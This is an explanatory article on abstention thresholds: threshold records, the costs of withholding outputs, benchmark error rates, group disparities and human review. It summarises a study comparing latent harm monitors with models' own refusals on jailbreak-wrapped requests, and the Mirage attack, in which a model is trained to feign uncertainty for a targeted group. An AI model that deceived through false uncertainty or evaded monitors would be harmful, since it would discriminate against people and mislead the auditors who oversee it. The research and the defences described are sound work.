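In *X-LocVul* (Le and Huynh, 2026), a threshold failed on later code even though the detector's accuracy was high. The detector searches C and C++ code for security flaws and passes a function on for further analysis only if its estimated probability of a flaw is above the threshold. On the later code, its AUROC was 0.782 and its accuracy was 96.6%, but it caught none of the flawed functions in any of five training runs. Accuracy was high only because 3.4% of the functions had flaws, so a detector that never flagged a function would have scored about the same.

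The passage of time doesn't fully explain the result. A detector of the same type caught only 4.7% of the flaws on the main test, so its threshold was already very strict. Le and Huynh also say the ranking may have weakened.

They recommend keeping a versioned record for each threshold, with the calibration data, the threshold's value, the expected share of positive cases, the allowed false-alarm rate, and the date and conditions of the last validation. This record shows why the threshold has its current value, which the log of a single decision does not. For an abstention rule, the expected share of positive cases is the model's error rate before any abstention. The last three rows below are additions based on the failures described above.

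| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.37, version 4 |
| Calibration data | 640 graded answers from March, 500 delivered with 5 errors |
| Error rate before abstention | 10% |
| False-alarm rate | At most 20% allowed, 14% measured |
| Validation date and conditions | 2 April, English billing questions only |
| Limit on selective risk | 2.5% at 95% confidence, with a measured bound of 2.1% |
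| Coverage | 78% |
| Model and score | Versions of the model, prompt template and probe, with the layer, positions and numeric precision |

The operator can use the record to see when the threshold no longer applies. If the company starts answering questions in Spanish, or the error rate before abstention rises to 20%, conditions no longer match those in the record and the operator needs to test the threshold again. Le and Huynh say that drift found by monitoring should trigger recalibration, and they warn against silently adjusting the threshold on the test data.

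Every change of model should trigger a test as well, and so should a change to the prompt template or the probe. Before release, the operator can:

1. Run the stored inputs through the new version and measure how many exceed the old threshold.
2. Grade the new version's outputs and check whether the score still ranks wrong ones above right ones.
3. Set a new threshold if the ranking holds, or retrain the probe and then set a threshold if it doesn't.
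4. Measure the selective risk and coverage on graded outputs not used in the earlier steps, and save the result as a new version of the record.

Scores can also become less reliable when users or training adapt to them, so the operator should keep grading random samples even if nobody has changed the system.

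## What do abstentions cost, and who bears the cost?

When a model abstains, users lose some correct outputs and wait for others, and reviewers do extra work. Some groups of people face more abstentions than others. The size of these effects depends heavily on how often the model is wrong to begin with.

### Correct outputs lost for each error stopped

Suppose a system produces 100,000 outputs, 1% of them wrong, and a rule catches 80% of the wrong ones with a 5% false-alarm rate. The rule withholds 800 of the 1,000 wrong outputs and 4,950 of the 99,000 correct ones, or 5,750 in total. The error rate among the delivered outputs falls from 1% to 0.21%. Only 13.9% of the withheld outputs are wrong, so the system loses about six correct outputs for each error it stops.

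The same rule looks very different on a model that makes more mistakes or fewer:

| Wrong before abstention | Outputs withheld | Share of withheld outputs that are wrong | Error rate among delivered outputs | Correct outputs lost per error stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5,075 | 1.6% | 0.02% | 62 |
| 1% | 5,750 | 13.9% | 0.21% | 6.2 |
| 10% | 12,500 | 64% | 2.3% | 0.56 |

With π for the share of outputs that are wrong, C for the share of those that the rule catches and F for the false-alarm rate, the last column is

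correct outputs lost per error stopped = (1 − π) × F / (π × C)

If withholding a wrong output does no harm, using the rule in the 1% case is better than delivering everything only if a wrong output does at least 6.2 times as much harm as withholding a correct one. That is probably true of a medical dose but not of a film recommendation. Even where the rule is better than delivering everything, its threshold may not be the best one. Finding the best threshold requires weighing the two harms for outputs near the threshold, as Chow's rule does.

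The false-alarm rate matters most when errors are rare. Suppose a stricter alarm catches only 60% of errors but has a 1% false-alarm rate. If 1% of the model's outputs are wrong, this alarm stops 600 errors and loses 990 correct outputs, or 1.65 for each error stopped. The delivered error rate is then 0.41%, about twice as high as with the previous alarm, but users lose 3,960 fewer correct outputs.

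### Similar accuracy, very different error rates

This trade-off doesn't show up on leaderboards that count only right answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that a model can decline to attempt (OpenAI, *Introducing SimpleQA*). o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly, and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly. But o4-mini abstained on only 1% and got 75% wrong, while the newer model abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong.

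Out of 1,000 questions, the newer model gave 490 fewer wrong answers than the older one and only 20 fewer right ones. Avoiding that many errors is well worth losing 20 right answers, but abstention may not explain the whole difference, because these are two different models. The newer model was still wrong on 54% of the questions it answered.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that common grading methods discourage abstention. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else, including "I don't know", earns 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average. Even a wild guess at someone's birthday therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know". They argue that models keep guessing because most of the main benchmarks reward it, and that adding a few hallucination tests won't change this.

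*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a newer benchmark from Artificial Analysis, penalises wrong answers. In v1.1, the October 2026 version, abstaining carries no penalty, and the net score runs from −100 to 100, with zero meaning that a model gave as many wrong answers as right ones. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, an answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 points on average, so a model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. This threshold is stricter than counting right answers, but still far too lenient for most medical or legal uses.

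The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers as a share of all questions the model didn't get right. It is easy to confuse with selective risk. The table converts the published figures into shares of all questions, so the values are approximate. The figures for the older version of the test come from Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon*. The table includes SimpleQA for reference, but scores from different tests aren't comparable.

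| Test and model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Wrong among full answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |
| SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| Older AA-Omniscience, GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 19% | 18% | 23% |
| Older AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Argon | 51% | 7% | 42% | 13% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1, Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |
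| AA-Omniscience v1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |

Claude Fable 5.1 has a hallucination rate of about 69% (22 out of 32), yet only 24% of its answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon gives about 90 fewer right answers per 1,000 questions than Fable and about 170 fewer wrong ones, so it is the better choice for anyone who considers a wrong answer more than about half as bad as a right answer is good. Argon loses more right answers for each error it avoids. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, it gives about 120 fewer right answers and 115 fewer wrong ones, a ratio of roughly one to one. Tom's Hardware reports Astra's hallucination rate as 51%, while Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reports 54%, which would put its wrong answers at 20% instead of 19%.

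### Does a monitor beat the model's own refusals?

In these comparisons, the model abstains on its own. A monitor that reads its hidden states is worth adding only if it detects more cases where the model should abstain, for the same number of false alarms, or detects cases the model misses.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) ran this comparison for harmful requests in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They tested refusal rather than abstention on likely errors, but the method would work for both.

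The study used 2,248 requests with misleading wording. The 1,712 harmful ones contained slang or misspellings, persuasive arguments, or jailbreaks, which wrap a request in a setup designed to get past a model's safety training. The 536 harmless ones were either innocent questions inside jailbreaks or ordinary requests with an alarming word added, such as a plan to "assassinate procrastination".

Across 15 open models, the median refusal rate was 4.5% for harmless requests and 32.1% for harmful ones. For each model, Mishra and colleagues set every monitor's threshold so that the monitor flagged exactly as many harmless requests as the model had refused. They then compared the shares of harmful requests caught.

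| Method | Harmful requests caught (median) |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard, at the end of the request | 23% |
| Word-frequency classifier, no hidden states | 24% |
| Linear probe, at the end of the request | 31.5% |
| The model's own refusals | 32.1% |
| Linear classifier on a separate model's sentence vectors | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier | 39.5% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 43.9% |

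Latent Guard, an existing monitor, measures whether a hidden state points more towards the average harmful request or the average harmless one. Applied to the hidden state at the end of the request, it did worse than the model's refusals in 13 of the 15 models. The linear probe, trained on 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless requests, roughly matched the refusals.

Latent Guard, measured just before the reply, outperformed the models' own refusals in 12 models and did worse in none. The median gain within a model was 7.4 percentage points, which is smaller than the 12-point difference between the two medians in the table.

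This better monitor's score mostly reflects whether the model is about to refuse, so it isn't an independent check. Mishra and colleagues showed this using requests that one model refused and another answered. They calculated the AUROC for how well each model's score predicted its own refusals on those requests, then added the two values and subtracted 1. If the scores depended only on the request, they would be the same for both models, so an AUROC of 0.7 for one would mean 0.3 for the other, and the result would be 0. The result was 0.42 for Latent Guard applied just before the reply, close to the 0.49 for the model's own probability of starting its reply with a refusal. For all 19 monitors applied at the end of the request, it was between 0.05 and 0.15.

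Of the 38 versions of the monitors, all those with a value of 0.25 or more beat the refusals, by 4 to 10 points. Those with a value of 0.18 or less each had a median gain of at most 3 points. So the monitors that clearly outperformed the model's decision were largely reproducing it, and those independent of it showed no clear improvement.

A copy can beat the original because a score includes near-refusals, while a count of refusals doesn't. Some of the gain also comes from how refusals were counted. Mishra and colleagues searched for stock phrases, so a refusal in other words counted as an answer. In an audit of 135 harmful requests that the models had supposedly answered, only 13 replies gave harmful help, and most of the rest were partial, sanitised or differently worded refusals. But when Mishra and colleagues read the openings of 12 replies that Latent Guard had flagged, three or four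 complied outright, so the monitor does catch some real failures.

The result also depends on the kind of request. When harmful requests included a persuasive argument, the models refused 4.7% of them, and most monitors caught more, up to 26% at the end of the request. When harmful requests were altered with slang, misspellings and similar changes, the models refused 64.8%, and most monitors at the end of the request caught only 30% to 62%.

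The monitors had their largest advantage over the models' refusals when the threshold was tuned to harmless requests with alarming words. Probes trained on 2,000 examples of each kind then caught 47 to 57 percentage points more of the harmful requests than the refusals did. But at that threshold, the linear probe at the end of the request also flagged 59% of the innocent questions in jailbreak wrappers, while the models refused 4%. Users with unusual prompt formats therefore get many more false alarms, while users whose harmless requests contain words like "murdering" get fewer.

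One weakness of the comparison is that it sets each threshold from only about 24 harmless requests per model. It also treats the monitor as a replacement for refusals, although an operator would normally use both. Using Latent Guard just before the model replies, in addition to the model's own refusals, would raise the share of harmful requests caught from 32% to about 44%, and the false-alarm rate from 4.5% to at most 9%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are and how many of the extra catches are real.

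A monitor may add more when it is used to prevent wrong answers than when it is used to block harmful requests. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's own abstentions were hardly better than random ones, so they are much easier to improve on than refusals of harmful requests.

### Which groups lose out

An abstention rule can lower the overall error rate and still make the answers worse for some people. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) found on five image and text datasets that abstention can widen existing accuracy gaps between groups. For some groups, withholding more predictions lowered the accuracy of the remaining ones.

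This happens when a model is confidently wrong about one group. Suppose that a classifier of birds has learned to rely on the background, because most of its training photographs of waterbirds show water. The rule withholds every prediction with low confidence:

| Photographs | Accuracy before | Withheld | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 landbirds on land | 960 of 1,000 = 96% | 90 (60 right) | 900 of 910 = 98.9% |
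| 100 waterbirds on land | 40 of 100 = 40% | 45 (25 right) | 15 of 55 = 27.3% |
| All | 1,000 of 1,100 = 90.9% | 135 (85 right) | 915 of 965 = 94.8% |

Overall accuracy rises by almost 4 points, but the gap between the groups grows from 56 points to 72. For waterbirds on land, the model is confident in 40 of its 60 wrong answers but only 15 of its 40 right ones, so the rule removes most of the right answers and keeps most of the mistakes.

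Jones and colleagues explain the pattern with the margin, a number that is positive for a right prediction and negative for a wrong one, and further from zero when the model is more confident. They prove that if a group's margins follow a symmetric distribution with a suitable shape, such as a bell curve, abstention improves the group's accuracy when it starts above 50% and reduces it when it starts below. For example, if the margins have a standard deviation of 1 and the system withholds every prediction with a margin between −1 and 1:

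- a group with an average margin of 1.5 goes from 93% to 99% accuracy
- a group with an average margin of 0.5 goes from 69% to 82%
- a group with an average margin of −0.5 goes from 31% to 18%

One remedy is to train the model to have similar accuracy in every group before adding abstention. In tests of models trained this way, abstention improved accuracy for every group.

In *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2021) propose a later remedy, which requires outputs with the same score to have the same error rate in every group. Suppose 20% of the outputs with a score of 0.2 are wrong in each group, and likewise for every other score. Lowering the threshold then always removes the outputs with the highest error rate, so it can't raise any group's selective risk. They prove that a condition of this kind makes abstention improve performance in all groups,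 and build a training penalty from it. In tests on four datasets of incomes, faces, online comments and chest X-rays, the method reduced the disparities between groups.

Neither remedy guarantees that groups get equal coverage. Suppose a model is wrong about 4% of one group of 1,000 people and 20% of another, and a rule withholds 80% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the correct ones in each group. The rule withholds 80 outputs in the first group and 200 in the second. Of the outputs delivered, 0.9% are wrong in the first group and 5% in the second, so the second group gets both more abstentions and more errors. Setting a separate threshold for each group can lower the second group's error rate, but only by withholding even more of its outputs.

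How much an abstention harms each person also depends on what happens next. A patient with good insurance may see a specialist the next day, while another waits months for the same appointment. An operator should therefore report coverage, error rate and waiting time for each group.

### When a person takes over

Passing withheld outputs to a person reduces errors only if that person is more accurate than the model on those cases. In the 1% example, the model is right in 86.1% of the withheld cases. If reviewers get 5% of them wrong, they make about 288 mistakes, more than the 200 errors that the rule missed. The final error rate over all 100,000 cases is then 0.49%, about half the rate without the rule. If reviewers get more than 13.9% of the withheld cases wrong, the system makes more errors with the rule than without it. That could happen, since an ambiguous scan may be hard for both the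 model and the reviewer.

Reviewers' accuracy also depends on what the system shows them. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) had people judge images from wildlife conservation, and varied whether they learned that the AI had deferred the case to them and whether they saw its prediction. Telling people about the deferral without showing the prediction significantly improved their accuracy.

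This may be because people know to look more carefully and aren't influenced by a prediction they don't see, which is more likely than usual to be wrong. But hiding the prediction isn't always best. In the 1% example, the prediction is right in most of the withheld cases, so hiding it deprives reviewers of useful information. The operator should test both showing and hiding the prediction with real reviewers, instead of combining the model's accuracy with the accuracy of people working alone.

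Review capacity sets another limit. At three minutes per case, the 5,750 withheld outputs take about 288 hours to review, and reviewers spend 86% of that time on correct outputs. If the model's error rate rises to 10%, the same threshold withholds 12,500 outputs, which take 625 hours to review. An organisation with just enough reviewers for normal conditions will therefore fall behind when the model is least reliable.

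Waiting times can rise sharply before reviewers reach full capacity. In a standard model of a queue, with random arrivals and exponentially distributed review times,

average time from arrival to decision = 1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of cases a reviewer can finish per hour and λ is the number that arrive. If a reviewer can finish 20 cases an hour and 15 arrive, the average is 12 minutes. If 19 arrive, it is an hour, and with 20 or more the queue keeps growing.

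If the system delivers the cases that reviewers don't reach, much of the protection is lost. Suppose reviewers have time for 4,000 of the 5,750 cases and pick them at random. The system then delivers the other 1,750, about 243 of them wrong, and the error rate among outputs delivered without review rises from 0.21% to 0.46%. Reviewing the riskiest cases first would help, as would a second automatic check that clears some false alarms, like the cascades described earlier. Otherwise, the operator has to hire more reviewers, accept a higher error rate or give more people no result.

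Someone could also overload the reviewers on purpose. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes earlier work in which outside attackers poison a model's training data so that many inputs trigger the fallback.

### Using uncertainty as an excuse

An institution can also misuse its own abstention rule. Suppose a lender doesn't want a certain group of customers. Rejecting them openly could lead to a discrimination case, but the lender can train its model to produce low-confidence predictions for them. The system then passes these applicants to a slow review with extra paperwork, and many give up. The record contains few rejections, and each abstention looks like caution.

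Rabanser and colleagues built such an attack, called Mirage, to show that it works. Outside the targeted group, the model trains as usual. Inside it, training pushes the model's probabilities towards these values, where C is the number of possible labels:

- right label: ε + (1 − ε) / C
- every other label: (1 − ε) / C

With two labels and ε = 0.2, the right label gets 60% and the wrong one 40%. The model still picks the right label, but a rule that requires 70% confidence withholds the result. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The last column gives this gap at the confidence level the attack targets.

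| Model and targeted group | Share of cases | Accuracy in the group | Overall calibration error | Gap at the targeted confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment: under 35, credit score below 600, home improvement loan | 2.2% | 93.6% → 93.7% | 0.009 → 0.029 | 0.11 |
| Income: married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 76.3% → 76.3% | 0.011 → 0.023 | 0.09 |
| Age from a photograph: white men | 22.9% | 61.7% → 61.8% | 0.067 → 0.173 | 0.33 |

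An accuracy audit would not detect the attack, because it barely changes accuracy. Comparing abstention rates between groups would reveal a difference, but the lender could reply that the model is really less certain about some applicants.

Calibration is a better test of that reply. If a model gives 60% confidence to a group of predictions and 94% of them are right, it is far less confident than it should be. Confidential Guardian, Rabanser and colleagues' proposed defence, runs the model on a reference set of labelled examples, groups the predictions by confidence, and checks whether the gap between confidence and accuracy at any level exceeds a limit the auditor chose. It checks each level separately because an average over everyone can hide a small targeted group.

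The lender may want to keep its model secret, and it could send the auditor false confidence values. Confidential Guardian handles both problems with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about data without revealing the data. The lender commits to one model and proves that the confidence values came from it, and the auditor learns only whether the model passed.

For the loan model, the proof takes 0.42 seconds per example, so a reference set of 1,000 people takes about 7 minutes. For the photograph model, Rabanser and colleagues estimate that it takes 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per example, so 1,000 photographs would take almost four days and 1.27 terabytes. Large language models would take far longer.

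The defence has more basic limits too:

- The reference set has to include enough people from the targeted group. The fewer it includes, the harder the attack is to detect.
- A larger ε makes the attack harder to detect, although it also makes the model's confidence less useful for singling out the group.
- Poor calibration can have innocent causes, so a failed audit is a reason to investigate, not proof of intent.

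Passing the audit doesn't prove that the abstention rule is fair. The proof covers the model's confidence but not the decision based on it, so a lender could still apply a stricter threshold to one group. If the rule used hidden states, the proof would also have to cover the probe and its threshold. Fixing the threshold in advance and logging every use makes this kind of cheating easier to find.

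A lender could also avoid collecting good data on people it doesn't want to lend to. The model would then be genuinely uncertain about them and would abstain on them more often, even if it were perfectly calibrated. An auditor would have to ask why the model is so uncertain about that group and whether the lender has tried to reduce the uncertainty.

Auditors also need to know the right answers. In lending, these are available mainly for people who received loans, because nobody observes whether someone would have repaid a loan they never got. If the lender has turned away nearly everyone in the targeted group, the auditor may have few examples with which to show that the model's uncertainty about them was false.
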